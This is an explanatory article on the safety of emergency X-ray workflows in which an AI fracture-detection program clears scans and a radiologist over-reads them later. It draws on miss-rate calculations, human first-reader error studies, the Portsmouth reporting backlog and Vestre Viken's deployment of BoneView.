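# When AI calls an emergency scan normal and the radiologist reads it later: how safe it is and how to oversee it

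## How the workflow runs and how its safety is measured

In emergency radiology, the first reading of an X-ray or CT scan usually determines what happens to the patient in the next hour. The definitive report often comes later, from a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) or, in some countries, from a reporting radiographer, who is trained and authorised to issue such reports as well as to take the images. This later reading is called the over-read, or a deferred over-read if it comes after the patient has gone home or started treatment. The first reader used to be a person, most often an emergency doctor or nurse. Some hospitals now get the first reading from a commercial AI program within minutes, and they send many patients home when the result is negative.

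The safety of this workflow depends on how often the AI misses something and how much the wait for the radiologist's reading then harms the patient. Most practical experience is with broken limbs. There is much less evidence on chest X-rays and CT, and a figure from one kind of scan does not apply to another.

### One patient with an injured wrist

Suppose a woman falls on her hand on a Friday evening and an out-of-hours doctor refers her to hospital for a wrist X-ray. *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens* (2026), a guideline from the Norwegian hospital trust Sykehuset i Vestfold, sets out what happens next. A radiographer takes the images, and the hospital's image archive forwards them to BoneView, Gleamer's fracture-detection program. About three minutes later, a positive, doubtful or negative result appears behind the last image. The radiographer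 looks at both the images and the result and decides where the patient goes next. If the result is positive, the patient goes to the injury clinic, or late in the evening to the emergency centre's desk. If it is negative, she collects an information sheet at reception and goes home, unless the referring doctor asked for something else or one of the hospital's exceptions applies. At that point, no hospital doctor has seen her or her X-ray.

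A radiologist or reporting radiographer does the over-read as soon as they have time. The North Denmark Region runs nearly the same scheme for patients referred by GPs. According to sundhed.dk's *AI-forløb ved mistanke om fraktur*, the radiologist there reads the images on the next working day, so the Friday patient would wait until Monday. If the over-read finds a fracture, the hospital has to recall her. In Vestfold, the person reading the images phones a nurse at the injury clinic, who contacts the patient and arranges a time for her to return. In the Danish scheme, the radiology department contacts the orthopaedic department, which calls the patient in and also informs her GP. Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste* (2026), a procedure for mobile X-ray units, treats the AI's answer as preliminary and the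 radiologist's as final. It makes a doctor in the radiology department responsible for the report, whatever the AI's answer was.

Problems that arise before the AI reads the image can lead to a missed fracture. Vestfold and North Denmark both exclude patients with a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone at the base of the thumb, from the send-home route, but this works only if the referring doctor found the tender spot and wrote it down. The radiographer may get a poor angle, or a plaster cast or jewellery may interfere with the image. The AI can also make mistakes. Sykehuset i Vestfold warns its radiographers that BoneView can mark even some obvious fractures negative.

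Only the radiographer can catch such an error before the patient leaves, and automation bias can make that less likely. This bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues followed BoneView's introduction at Vestre Viken, another Norwegian trust whose radiographers send AI-negative patients home. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* records a concern that staff there would rely too heavily on the program and trust their own assessment less. The same bias can affect the radiologist if the AI's answer is on the screen during the over-read. Even when the radiologist finds the error, the recall can fail because of, for example, a wrong telephone number or an unopened message.

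The over-read is also limited because the radiologist looks at the same X-ray as the program. Both will miss a fracture that does not show on it, and comparing their readings will not reveal the miss. Scaphoid fractures are a well-known example. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends that doctors consider MRI as the first scan when they suspect one, according to committee papers for NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures in on X-rays* (2024).

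### Reordering the queue and replacing the report

Many AI programs in radiology only change the order in which the radiologist reads scans. They move scans with a suspected finding to the top of the list, and nobody is treated or sent home on the program's answer alone. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reports from its own data on more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays that the mean time to a report fell from about two days to under eight hours for those showing a fracture. The risk is that a scan wrongly marked negative waits longer for the radiologist than it otherwise would.

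Other programs report some scans without a radiologist reading them. ChestLink, which Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* advertises to hospitals, identifies adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, signs off their reports automatically and sends the rest to a radiologist. Because no radiologist reads the scans that ChestLink signs off, a missed finding stays missed until the patient falls ill, has another scan or an audit finds the error.

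Sending patients home on the AI's answer and reading their scans later lies between these two. The answer takes effect at once, as it does with ChestLink, but a radiologist still reads every image. An error therefore stands only from the time the patient leaves until the over-read and recall correct it. That interval depends far more on staffing than on the software. Clinical experts told NICE that reports in urgent care can come days or even weeks late, although its guideline recommends a definitive report before the patient leaves. A program may therefore be tolerable with a next-day over-read but not with one that comes three weeks later.

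### What a negative answer covers

An AI-negative scan is one on which the program reports none of the findings on a fixed list, which differs between products. BoneView's list covers fractures, dislocations, effusions (fluid in a joint) and bone lesions. According to a comparison by NICE, two competing programs, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert, also detect lung nodules, small round spots that occasionally prove to be cancer. BoneView does not, although it accepts rib X-rays, which show part of the lung. If a man has a rib X-ray after a fall, and his ribs are intact but there is a nodule behind one of them, BoneView's negative result is correct for the findings on its list, but the scan is not normal. An accuracy study would not count the missed nodule as an error, because such studies score a program only on the findings they were designed to test.

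A torn ligament or tendon in a limb can matter as much as a small fracture but may not show on an X-ray. Vestre Viken therefore requires an emergency consultation for patients with suspected injuries other than fractures, as Antonopoulos reports in the *Daily Bulletin* of the Radiological Society of North America. BoneView sometimes labels one image in an examination "out of scope" because it cannot analyse it, but still gives a negative result for the whole examination. In that case, Sykehuset i Vestfold tells the radiographer to examine the images closely.

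Whether a scan counts as negative also depends on the threshold, the score below which the program clears it, and hospitals using the same program can set different thresholds. At Vestre Viken, according to Severinsen and colleagues, a score above 90% counts as positive, 50% to 90% as doubtful and under 50% as negative. With a stricter threshold of 20%, the program would clear fewer scans and miss fewer findings, and more patients would stay to see a doctor.

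### Counting the misses

A false negative is a scan with a real finding that the AI marked negative. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a finding that the AI detects, and specificity is the share of scans without one that it correctly marks negative. Researchers usually report these two because they describe the program and do not depend directly on how many of the patients are injured. Neither measures how likely the woman with the sore wrist is to have a fracture despite the AI's negative result, which is what she would want to know. The miss rate among negatives does, because it is the share of AI-negative scans that contain a finding. Most papers report it as the negative predictive value, which is one minus this rate.

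Suppose 1,000 patients come for an X-ray, 300 of them have a fracture, and the program has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%. It detects 279 of the fractures and misses 21. Of the 700 patients without a fracture, it clears 665 and wrongly flags 35. The AI-negative group is therefore 686 people, 21 of whom have a fracture. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for a clinic where only one patient in ten has a fracture.

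| Per 1,000 patients | 30% have a fracture | 10% have a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures detected | 279 | 93 |
| Fractures missed | 21 | 7 |
| Patients without a fracture, marked negative | 665 | 855 |
| All AI-negative patients | 686 | 862 |
| Misses as a share of all scans | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Misses as a share of all fractures | 7% | 7% |
| Misses as a share of AI-negative scans | 3.1% | 0.8% |

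A hospital could truthfully report 2.1%, 3.1% or 7% for the same 21 patients. The lowest figure comes from dividing by every scan, including the 314 that the program flagged and whose owners did not go home on its word. The highest describes the program's eyesight, so to speak, and says nothing about how many people were exposed to it. Only the middle one gives the risk of a patient with a negative answer, and it moves with the mix of patients even when the software stays exactly as it was. With *p* for the share of patients who have a fracture, it is

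(1 − sensitivity) × *p* ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)].

The example's figures are realistic for limbs, though slightly optimistic. *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics* (Sukhbaatar, Davies and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of commercial programs and found a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 92.1%. For wrists alone, the pooled sensitivity was 90.0%, with a wide confidence interval of 72% to 97%. Some of the studies in that literature used selected cases. *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (AuntMinnie, 2026) reports lower sensitivity, between 80% and 86%, when the program RBfracture was tested on 1,500 consecutive patients. For wrists, hands and fingers, sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. Lowering the example's sensitivity from 93% to 80% raises the misses from 21 to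 60 and the miss rate among negatives from 3.1% to 8.3%.

A program that misses a larger share of injuries can still have a smaller share of wrong negative answers if fewer of the scans it reads show an injury. In Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues' *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025), BoneView detected 89% of the injuries, but about 8% of its negative answers were wrong, because 413 of the 998 X-rays showed an injury. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, from MacKay Memorial Hospital, describes a test of a different program on 23,251 emergency chest X-rays in shadow mode, which means that it processed real scans without influencing care. That program missed a quarter of the rib fractures, but only 0.8% of its negative answers were wrong, because only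 about 3% of the X-rays showed a rib fracture (calculated from the study's other figures). The researchers took the radiologist's report as the truth, so a fracture that both the program and the radiologist missed would have counted as a correct negative.

A negative predictive value is almost uninformative when very few patients have the condition. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-department sample in which an AI had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. Only four of the 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the AI found three of them. A program that marked every X-ray negative would have scored 98.8%. The reviewers conclude that such values do not transfer to settings like major trauma, where more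 patients have the condition, and that an AI-negative result cannot exclude a significant finding on its own.

### From misses to harm

Most misses do no lasting damage, so a count of misses is not yet a count of injuries. A simple estimate multiplies three things:

expected harm = number of AI-negative patients × miss rate among negatives × chance that the delay until the over-read worsens the outcome.

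In the example with 30% fractures, the first two factors give 21 missed patients per 1,000 X-rays. The third factor is the share of those patients who are harmed, which few hospitals have tried to measure. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* describes one that did, Bærum hospital in the Vestre Viken trust, where Kjetil Gundro Brurberg's team examined BoneView's results from January 2024. The team judged that one of the program's 24 false negatives, a finger fracture in need of treatment, might have had consequences for the patient. Applying that rate, about 4%, to the 21 missed patients gives a little under one patient possibly harmed per 1,000 X-rays, or about 0.3 where one patient in ten has a fracture.

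That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single event among 24 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and at the top of that range more than four patients per 1,000 would come to harm. The radiographers at Bærum could also overrule the program, so some of the 24 patients may never have gone home untreated. If so, the figure partly reflects alert staff and understates the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

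There is still good reason to expect the third factor to be low for a small wrist fracture. The bone is stable, the patient tends to spare the sore hand, and the treatment on Monday is often the same as it would have been on Friday. Severinsen and colleagues write that the consequences of a missed fracture were low if the patient went home one day and came back the next. Their interviews and observations could not test this judgement, and it applies only to that interval. NICE lists loss of function, deformity, nerve damage and, in some cases, death among the harms from missed fractures. The third factor therefore rises with each day the over-read is delayed, and it starts higher for a hip than for a finger.

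If lung nodules are not on the program's list of findings, it will never flag one, and every patient with a nodule and an otherwise negative scan will leave without knowing about it. But a cancerous nodule generally grows over weeks and months, so reading the scan two days late should change very little. The patient could be harmed if the over-read never takes place, or if the report doesn't reach someone who will arrange the follow-up scan. This reasoning is based on how fast the disease progresses, and the fracture studies give no rate for nodules.

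A delay of hours can decide the outcome of bleeding inside the skull, because blood may keep collecting and pressing on the brain while doctors could still operate or reverse a blood-thinning drug. *Advancements in smart healthcare in emergency trauma care* cites one study in which mortality after 30 and 120 days was lower when a program moved suspected bleeds up the reading queue. This association fits what doctors know of the condition, but it does not prove that the faster reports saved lives. As a hypothetical example, if a head-CT program performed as in the right-hand column of the table and missed seven bleeds, and waiting until the next day harmed one in three of those patients, more than two people per 1,000 would be worse off, compared with 0.3 for limb fractures at the same miss rate. Their harm could be death or permanent disability. The formula gives a stiff finger and a death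 the same weight, so a hospital has to calculate the harm separately for each kind of finding and consider severity as well as number.

The result is also a gross figure. To find out how much harm the AI adds or prevents, one has to subtract the harm that would have come from fractures a human first reader would have missed in the same patients, which could be a large share of the total. In the emergency-department sample that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe, the AI and the emergency physicians each detected 87.5% of the fractures.

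## Before AI: emergency staff and trainees read first, radiologists check later

Hospitals were delaying the radiologist's check long before they had AI. In many emergency departments, a doctor reads the evening's X-rays and a radiology trainee reads the night's CT scans. Staff treat patients based on those readings until a radiologist reviews the images the next morning. An AI program that calls scans normal replaces one of these first readers or is used alongside them, so the fair comparison is with their error rate.

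### Emergency doctors and X-rays

At a community hospital in Wheeling, West Virginia, no radiologist read X-rays between early evening and the next morning. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) reviewed three years of the logbook in which the day-shift doctor recorded each correction. Emergency doctors had read 16,111 X-rays alone, and the radiologist disagreed with them on 1,044, or 6.5%. About three quarters of these discrepancies needed no action. For example, a doctor might have overlooked a patch of pneumonia but started antibiotics anyway, or suspected a fracture that was not there. Another 22% of the discrepancies required a phone call to the patient, the pharmacy or a ward. There were 20 return visits, equal to 0.1% of all the X-rays. Two of the 20 cases were dangerous, both small pneumothoraces,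 and one of those patients was already in a hospital bed.

Over the same three years, the discrepancy rate was 6.5%, the rate of corrections that led to action was about 1.6%, and the recall rate was 0.1%. A comparison between an AI and "the human error rate" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which rate it uses. The rates also vary widely between hospitals. Tranovich and colleagues cite one count of 151,693 examinations, with discrepancies in 3% and a need for emergency treatment in 0.06%, and a Swiss count in which 17.9% of X-ray readings were discrepant and 5.7% had clinically important differences.

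The doctors in Wheeling missed roughly 115 fractures, and about 6,200 of their X-rays were of arms or legs. Some of the missed fractures were in ribs or vertebrae, but if all had been in limbs, the doctors would have missed about 18 per 1,000 limb X-rays. That is close to the 21 per 1,000 in the previous section's worked example for AI, though the two figures are only loosely comparable because nobody recorded how many of Wheeling's patients had a fracture. At most 20 of the patients with missed fractures had to come back, so most of these fractures must have needed either no further treatment or only treatment that could be arranged by phone.

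A Dutch study helps explain why. Emergency doctors at a hospital in Nijmegen treated 25,957 fractures between 2012 and 2017. *Radiologic discrepancies in diagnosis of fractures in a Dutch teaching emergency department* (Mattijssen-Horstink, Langeraar and colleagues, 2020) identified 289 that the doctors had at first missed on the X-ray. Of these, 132 then needed a cast or brace and 27 needed an operation. In 110 cases treatment did not change during the first week, mostly because the emergency doctor had examined the patient and already begun the right treatment. For example, doctors there put every patient with a suspected scaphoid fracture in a cast, whatever the X-ray showed.

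An emergency doctor who misreads the X-ray has still felt the wrist, and may splint it on suspicion. A patient whom a radiographer sends home on an AI-negative result has not been examined this way at the hospital, and has had only whatever examination the referring doctor did. Two first readers with the same sensitivity can therefore leave different numbers of patients untreated, so the figures for harm with human first readers probably do not apply to AI.

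The 289 missed fractures are 1.1% of the total, which would give the Dutch doctors a sensitivity of almost 99%, well above the 92% that Sukhbaatar and colleagues pooled for commercial AI programs. The Dutch figure is almost certainly too high, because the hospital learned of a miss only when a colleague filled in a form. A patient who went elsewhere, or who recovered at home from an unseen fracture, was not counted. Not all the misses were trivial, since more than a third of those in patients aged 65 and over were in the pelvis or hip.

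Studies find more errors when researchers re-read every X-ray than when they rely on forms and logbooks. In *After-hour trauma-radiograph interpretation in the emergency centre of a District Hospital* (Liu, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2022), two radiologists read all 140 usable trauma X-rays from two weekends at a busy South African hospital, where junior doctors had made the first reading. The doctors had correctly read only 18 of the 49 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 38%, and almost a quarter of the X-rays they had called normal were abnormal. The scoring was strict, giving no credit to a doctor who found only one of two injuries on an image. Counted by injury, the doctors found 43 of 74, including all eight pneumothoraces, but the researchers judged 25 of the 31 missed injuries clinically significant.

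The Dutch and South African figures probably mark the two ends of the range for trauma, with the Dutch figure too favourable because of how staff collected the errors and the South African one drawn from junior doctors working under heavy pressure. Both figures are for doctors, so they may not apply where a nurse makes the first reading.

For chest X-rays the human baseline is less certain. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (Rudolph, Fink and colleagues, 2021), nine doctors in Munich read 563 chest X-rays, a set with more disease than an ordinary shift would bring. Each of the three non-radiology residents did not suspect a pneumothorax in up to half or more of the cases where a senior radiologist had some suspicion of one. For radiology residents the share was around 20% to 30%. Because one radiologist's faint suspicion counted as a finding, these figures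 are upper limits on the rate of missed disease. They also seem inconsistent with the South African result, where all eight pneumothoraces were found, but seven of those eight were in patients with penetrating injuries such as stab wounds, in whom any doctor would be looking for one.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier literature in which emergency doctors had clinically significant discrepancies on 1% to 2% of chest X-rays. The study itself compared an AI that writes whole reports with radiologists who read overnight images from a remote site. Of 500 chest X-rays, 164 were abnormal according to the hospital radiologist's final report. The remote radiologists missed about 14 of these, and the AI missed about 25. Emergency doctors who graded the reports without knowing their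 source found no significant difference in errors that would have changed treatment. These results suggest that an AI can come close to a human first reader on chest X-rays, although it missed more of the abnormal ones in this test.

### Trainees and overnight CT

At night, the first person to read a CT scan is often a radiologist in training. At Nottingham University Hospitals, consultants check these provisional reports the next morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared the trainees' reports with the consultants' for every such CT and MRI scan over three weeks in 2022. Of 993 reports, the consultants changed 144 (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%) the change could have altered treatment, and in 18 (1.8%) the trainee had missed or misread something critical. In four in five of the 56 cases, the trainee had not mentioned the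 finding. Neither the trainee's seniority nor the hour of the night made a significant difference.

Errors that could have altered treatment appeared in 8.3% of reports on scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, against 4.5% for scans of the head and its blood vessels (calculated from the study's counts). Other hospitals have found similar rates. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT scans that trainees had read first, and major discrepancies in 6%. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, trainees and staff radiologists differed on 60 of 694 CT scans of the lung arteries, which doctors order to look for clots. In most of those cases, one of them was undecided. They contradicted each other on 21 of the 596 scans where both gave a definite answer, or 3.5%.

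Corrections that could change treatment are thus several times as common for overnight CT as for X-rays in Wheeling. An AI first reader may therefore have more to offer on CT, but a trainee reports on everything in the scan, while a head-CT program typically looks for a short list of findings. Even a program that spots bleeding better than trainees do covers only part of their job.

Dean and colleagues reviewed the 144 patients' records again two years later and found no documented harm, even among the 18 with major errors. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from next-morning over-reads and few patients. With no harm among the 56 whose treatment might have changed, the true rate of harm in that group could still be about 5%. A late correction can also affect a patient without causing lasting damage. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*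 describes 64 corrected reports, nearly all of CT scans, and 33 of the patients had surgery or another procedure later than they otherwise would have.

### What AI did with the doctors' mistakes

An AI could be useful without being the better reader if it and the doctor miss different things. A French study makes it possible to check this case by case. At Valenciennes General Hospital, emergency doctors read X-rays first and a radiologist reported them within 12 hours, or 24 at weekends. For *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) later ran Milvue Suite, a commercial program for limb and chest X-rays, on images from 1,772 patients seen in 2020. None of the doctors had seen its output. Parpaleix is co-founder and chairman of Milvue.

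The two doctors disagreed on 190 patients. A senior radiologist reviewed these cases, changed the radiologist's diagnosis in 18, and found the emergency doctor wrong in the other 172, or 9.7% of all patients. The program gave the right answer in 155 of those 172. Only 39 of the 172 errors were missed findings, and the program caught 32 of them. The other 133 were false alarms, in which the emergency doctor saw something that was not there.

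The program also made mistakes in cases that the doctors got right. Of the 44 findings it missed, the emergency doctors had found 37. The table, calculated from the study's totals, shows what would have happened if the hospital had acted on the doctor's reading alone, the program's reading alone, or a positive reading from either.

| Whose answer counts | Missed, of 616 patients with a finding | False alarms, of 1,156 without one | Miss rate among negatives |
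|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | 39 | 133 | 3.7% |
| AI program | 44 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Either one | 7 | 290 | 0.8% |

Replacing the doctor with the program would have left 32 patients better off and 37 worse off. Using both would have cut the misses by more than four fifths, but flagged half of all the patients. Real doctors would not behave like the bottom row, because they would dismiss some of the program's alarms, rightly or wrongly. They might also trust a negative answer over their own suspicion and miss the findings in some of those 37 patients. No doctor in the study read with the program's help, so it can't show how large either effect is.

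The results also combine limb and chest cases. The program did best on arms and worst on chests, but with so few chest cases the difference was not statistically significant. The senior radiologist reviewed only the cases in dispute, so if both doctors overlooked a fracture that the program found, the study scored the program as wrong.

In Singapore, radiologists tested another program, RBfracture, on 42 limb and pelvis X-rays from 2019 that emergency doctors had misread after hours. It found 15 of the 20 fractures that the doctors had missed and rejected 21 of the 22 that they had wrongly diagnosed. Four of its five misses were at the elbow, near the top of the radius, where people also miss fractures. These results don't show that the program could safely take over, because the radiologists ran it only on X-rays that the doctors had misread. It could not do worse than the doctors on those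 X-rays, and the test could not reveal findings like the 37 in Valenciennes.

All these comparisons treat the over-read as the truth, or nearly so, but over-reads can be wrong. In Nijmegen, the radiologists missed 94 of the 289 fractures. Surgeons caught 59 of those at a morning meeting or in the outpatient clinic. The other 35 were found only after the patient came back, and 12 of them were not visible on the first X-ray even in hindsight. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, two specialists in bone imaging reviewed 1,006 limb X-ray reports and found that the radiologists who wrote them had a sensitivity of 86%. The emergency doctors in Valenciennes had a sensitivity of 94%, but the bone-imaging specialists applied a stricter standard, so these figures don't show that emergency doctors read X-rays better than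 radiologists do. An AI's published sensitivity also depends on who decided what was on the image.

### When the over-read comes late, or not at all

Patients may leave the emergency department before a radiologist's correction arrives. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, asked emergency doctors at two Toronto hospitals to log every trainee error they considered clinically significant. Half of the staff radiologists' corrections reached the emergency doctor within five hours, but 19 of the 28 patients in the log (67.9%) had already left when the correction came. The doctors reached all of those who had left by telephone. Nine of the 28 needed a different decision about hospital admission, and six needed surgical treatment.

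That percentage is two thirds of the 28 errors logged in 18,185 examinations, and the doctors had to remember to write each error down. They logged eight errors in 2,798 head CTs (0.3%), while Nottingham's consultants found errors in 4.5% of comparable scans. Different definitions explain some of that gap, but busy doctors forgetting to fill in the study binder probably explains more. With so few cases, the true share of patients who had left could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Still, a correction a few hours later often means recalling the patient, for CT as well as limb imaging, and hospitals that use AI at night also recall patients the next day.

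Unlike in Toronto and Nottingham, most chest and abdominal X-rays from the emergency department at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, never got an over-read. In July 2017, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England, found 23,000 chest X-rays from the previous 12 months that no radiologist or suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed. The hospital had left the reading to doctors on its wards and in its emergency department. Some junior doctors told the inspectors that they had no proper training for this and did not feel competent to do it. Earlier audits had found errors in such readings, but the hospital trust had not assessed the risk.

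The inspectors learned of three patients with lung cancer who had come to significant harm. HSJ's *Patient deaths and “significant harm” after radiology failings at Portsmouth Hospitals Trust* describes one of them. A junior doctor looked at the patient's X-ray in 2014 and found nothing abnormal. A year later a GP sent the patient for another, and the radiologist who reported it thought the cancer was already visible on the first. An incident report held by the Gosport Independent Panel, apparently on the same patient, records a possible missed chance of a cure. This delay of a year was much longer than the two-day wait for a radiologist in which, as the previous section argued, a nodule hardly changes.

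CQC ordered the trust to clear the backlog, trace any patients who had been harmed and send it weekly figures. According to nhsfunding.info, two deaths and one case of harm were already known, and the trust found three more patients with severe harm as it worked through more than 30,000 chest, abdominal and spinal X-rays.

HSJ's *Patients suffered severe harm caused by delays reviewing chest x-rays* reports that Verita, a consultancy that examined the affair, thought the decision to put plain X-rays last "justifiable" given the shortage of radiologists. Verita argued that the number of patients harmed did not exceed the accepted error rate of a qualified radiologist, 3.5% to 5%. But that rate counts misread images, most of which harm nobody. Six patients in 30,000 is 0.02%, and almost any backlog would look acceptable if its rate of harm were compared with 5%. The vice-president of the Royal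 College of Radiologists said that the trust's decision went against the college's recommended practice.

CQC had also found serious reporting delays at hospitals in Worcester and Kettering, as well as in Portsmouth, and in July 2018 it published a national review, *Radiology review*. Among the 30 trusts it examined closely, the target for reporting an emergency scan ranged from one hour to two working days. Four other trusts, all in London or Kent, had reported significant backlogs at the end of 2017 but had cleared or greatly reduced them by the time of the review. The review found that even trusts that monitored their performance did not always report on time, and that on average 14% of radiology posts were vacant. In a later follow-up, the Royal College of Radiologists found that hospitals reported fewer than a third of emergency images within four hours, according to the Society of Radiographers'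 *More reporting radiographers needed to reduce delays*.

The case of Tromsø, in northern Norway, is evidence that staff saw a danger, but weaker evidence that late reading harmed patients. *X-rAI* (Grønvoll, Giske and colleagues, 2024) describes an investigation by the newspaper iTromsø, whose journalists obtained letters from doctors at the University Hospital of North Norway. The letters warned of patients who were dead or dying because the radiology department had too little capacity. The account does not say how many patients were affected or how long their images had waited, and the breach of the law that the hospital admitted concerned a birth. It also mentions a locum who did not check the X-rays he was supposed to check. The hospital first said that his errors had no consequences for patients and later declined to comment on the question. Backlog figures would miss this kind of failure,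 because an image can pass as checked when nobody has looked at it.

Portsmouth also shows which over-reads a hospital gives up first. Its radiologists went on reporting all children's images, and the chest X-rays that GPs, nurses and physiotherapists had requested. They stopped reporting those that a hospital doctor had supposedly interpreted already. An AI-negative scan is in the same position. The patient has gone home and no one is asking for the report, so it is the easiest work to postpone when staff are short. Without a deadline and someone who notices when it is missed, a deferred over-read may never happen, even if no one decided to drop it.

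## Vestre Viken, Norway: radiographers send AI-negative patients home

Since late 2023, radiographers at the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken have sent thousands of patients home after a negative answer from the AI program BoneView, and a radiologist has read the images later. The trust's four hospitals and one infirmary serve about 500,000 people west of Oslo. Researchers followed the project from the start, and a team at one of the hospitals checked a month of BoneView's answers, so the public record is unusually full. It contains strong evidence on waiting times, reasonable evidence on accuracy and almost none on what happened to the patients.

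### Choosing and testing the program

The trust began looking for AI in 2020, when its imaging volume was growing by 5% to 10% a year and its staffing was not keeping up. The procurement took two years, according to Severinsen and colleagues. The trust sent vendors a short invitation and held long discussions with each qualified one before writing the final purchase document. During this process, it decided to buy a platform from Philips and Blackford that let it swap one program for another. It started with BoneView because that program had the best clinical documentation and because the trust regarded fractures as a low-risk place to start.

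The documentation still did not convince the clinicians. BoneView has the CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in Europe, but the mark does not guarantee that the program is accurate on a particular hospital's patients. The trust therefore tested it on its own X-rays. Its head of imaging, Jon Haakon Malmer-Høvik, described the stages at a meeting of the Norwegian Directorate of Health, and his slides are in Helsedirektoratet's *Velkommen til workshop om validering og testing av KI-løsninger for klinisk bruk* (2025). Bærum Hospital ran three rounds, first on 634 past cases covering all bones and joints, both normal and injured, then on 462 consecutive past cases from routine work, and finally on 502 new cases as they came in. The total of 1,598 is consistent with the 1,600 images that Severinsen and colleagues mention. The other hospitals then tested a little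 over 100 cases each, about 300 in total, and compared their results with Bærum's.

In the 634 cases, BoneView detected 90.7% of the injuries and the radiologists detected 92.6%. BoneView was wrong in 6.2% of the cases it called negative, compared with 5.0% for the radiologists, a difference of 12 more missed injuries per 1,000 patients cleared.

The program and the radiologists missed partly different injuries. With BoneView's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93% to 98%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* (2024). Radiologists who could see the program's marks still missed 2% of the injuries, so at most about 2% were missed by both, while BoneView alone missed about 9%. As a rough estimate, a radiologist who later reads the AI-negative scans should therefore find at least four in five of the injuries that the program missed.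 Up to one in five would be missed again, and those patients would never get a call. These figures come from a test, and a tired radiologist working through Monday's backlog might do worse.

BoneView went live on 29 August 2023, and the trust introduced it one site at a time, holding a workshop at each hospital beforehand. The last two sites, Ringerike Hospital and the infirmary in Hallingdal, started on 11 and 12 December, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually*. By then the program had analysed X-rays from about 5,500 patients. The trust had involved radiologists at every step, but Severinsen and colleagues report that it did not consult the radiographers before the launch, even though they would be the program's main users and decide who went home.

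### Three answers and three routes

If BoneView's result is positive (a score above 90%), the radiographer sends the patient to the emergency department for treatment. If it is doubtful (50% to 90%), the patient waits for a radiologist to look at the images. If it is negative (below 50%), the patient goes home unless the referring doctor has asked for a review or the radiographer disagrees with the result. The radiographer formally makes the decision because the manufacturer is allowed to market BoneView only as decision support.

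According to Malmer-Høvik's slides, between 48% and 58% of examinations each month from November 2023 to March 2025 were negative, 6% to 8% were doubtful and the rest were positive. The trust monitors these shares to check the program. A sudden jump could reveal a technical fault, for example after a change of X-ray equipment. But the share of negatives would be the same whether 2% or 6% of them were wrong, so this monitoring cannot detect a gradual rise in missed fractures.

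Before BoneView, each hospital had its own routine, but patients generally went back to the emergency department after the X-ray and waited, often for several hours, until a radiologist had assessed the images. In Wheeling and Valenciennes, by contrast, an emergency doctor read the images and decided what happened first. Because the new workflow in Norway postponed a radiologist's reading that patients used to get before they left, the fair comparison for BoneView's 6.2% is the radiologists' 5.0%. Patients now wait less, but the first answer is slightly less accurate and many of them are not examined by a hospital doctor.

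Sources differ on how long the radiologist's reading is postponed. Severinsen and colleagues write that radiologists assess all the images the following day. In slides on the pilot, Malmer-Høvik promises a report on the first working day. Philips' *How Vestre Viken Hospital Trust is empowering precision care* (2026) puts the reading within the next available shift. Line Tveiten, the radiographer who led the implementation, told Antonopoulos that radiologists sign off examinations as their schedules allow. None of these is a measured time. The trust's case for safety depends on recalling patients the next day, but a reading that depends on radiologists' schedules could come considerably later in a busy week.

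### Shorter waits, but no time saved for radiologists

Tveiten presented the trust's results in December 2024 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Of 35,000 patients, radiographers had sent 8,500 home directly. This had saved 6,000 consultations with emergency doctors and a total of 250 days of waiting, or about 42 minutes for each patient sent home.

Philips, which sells the platform, gave newer totals in February 2026: 74,000 patients, 594 days of waiting and 13,800 consultations avoided. It also reported saving 3,100 hours of doctors' time, "equivalent to 1.9 full-time clinical roles". One doctor works about that many hours in 1.9 years, and the total built up over roughly two years, so the saving was equivalent to about one full-time doctor across four hospitals.

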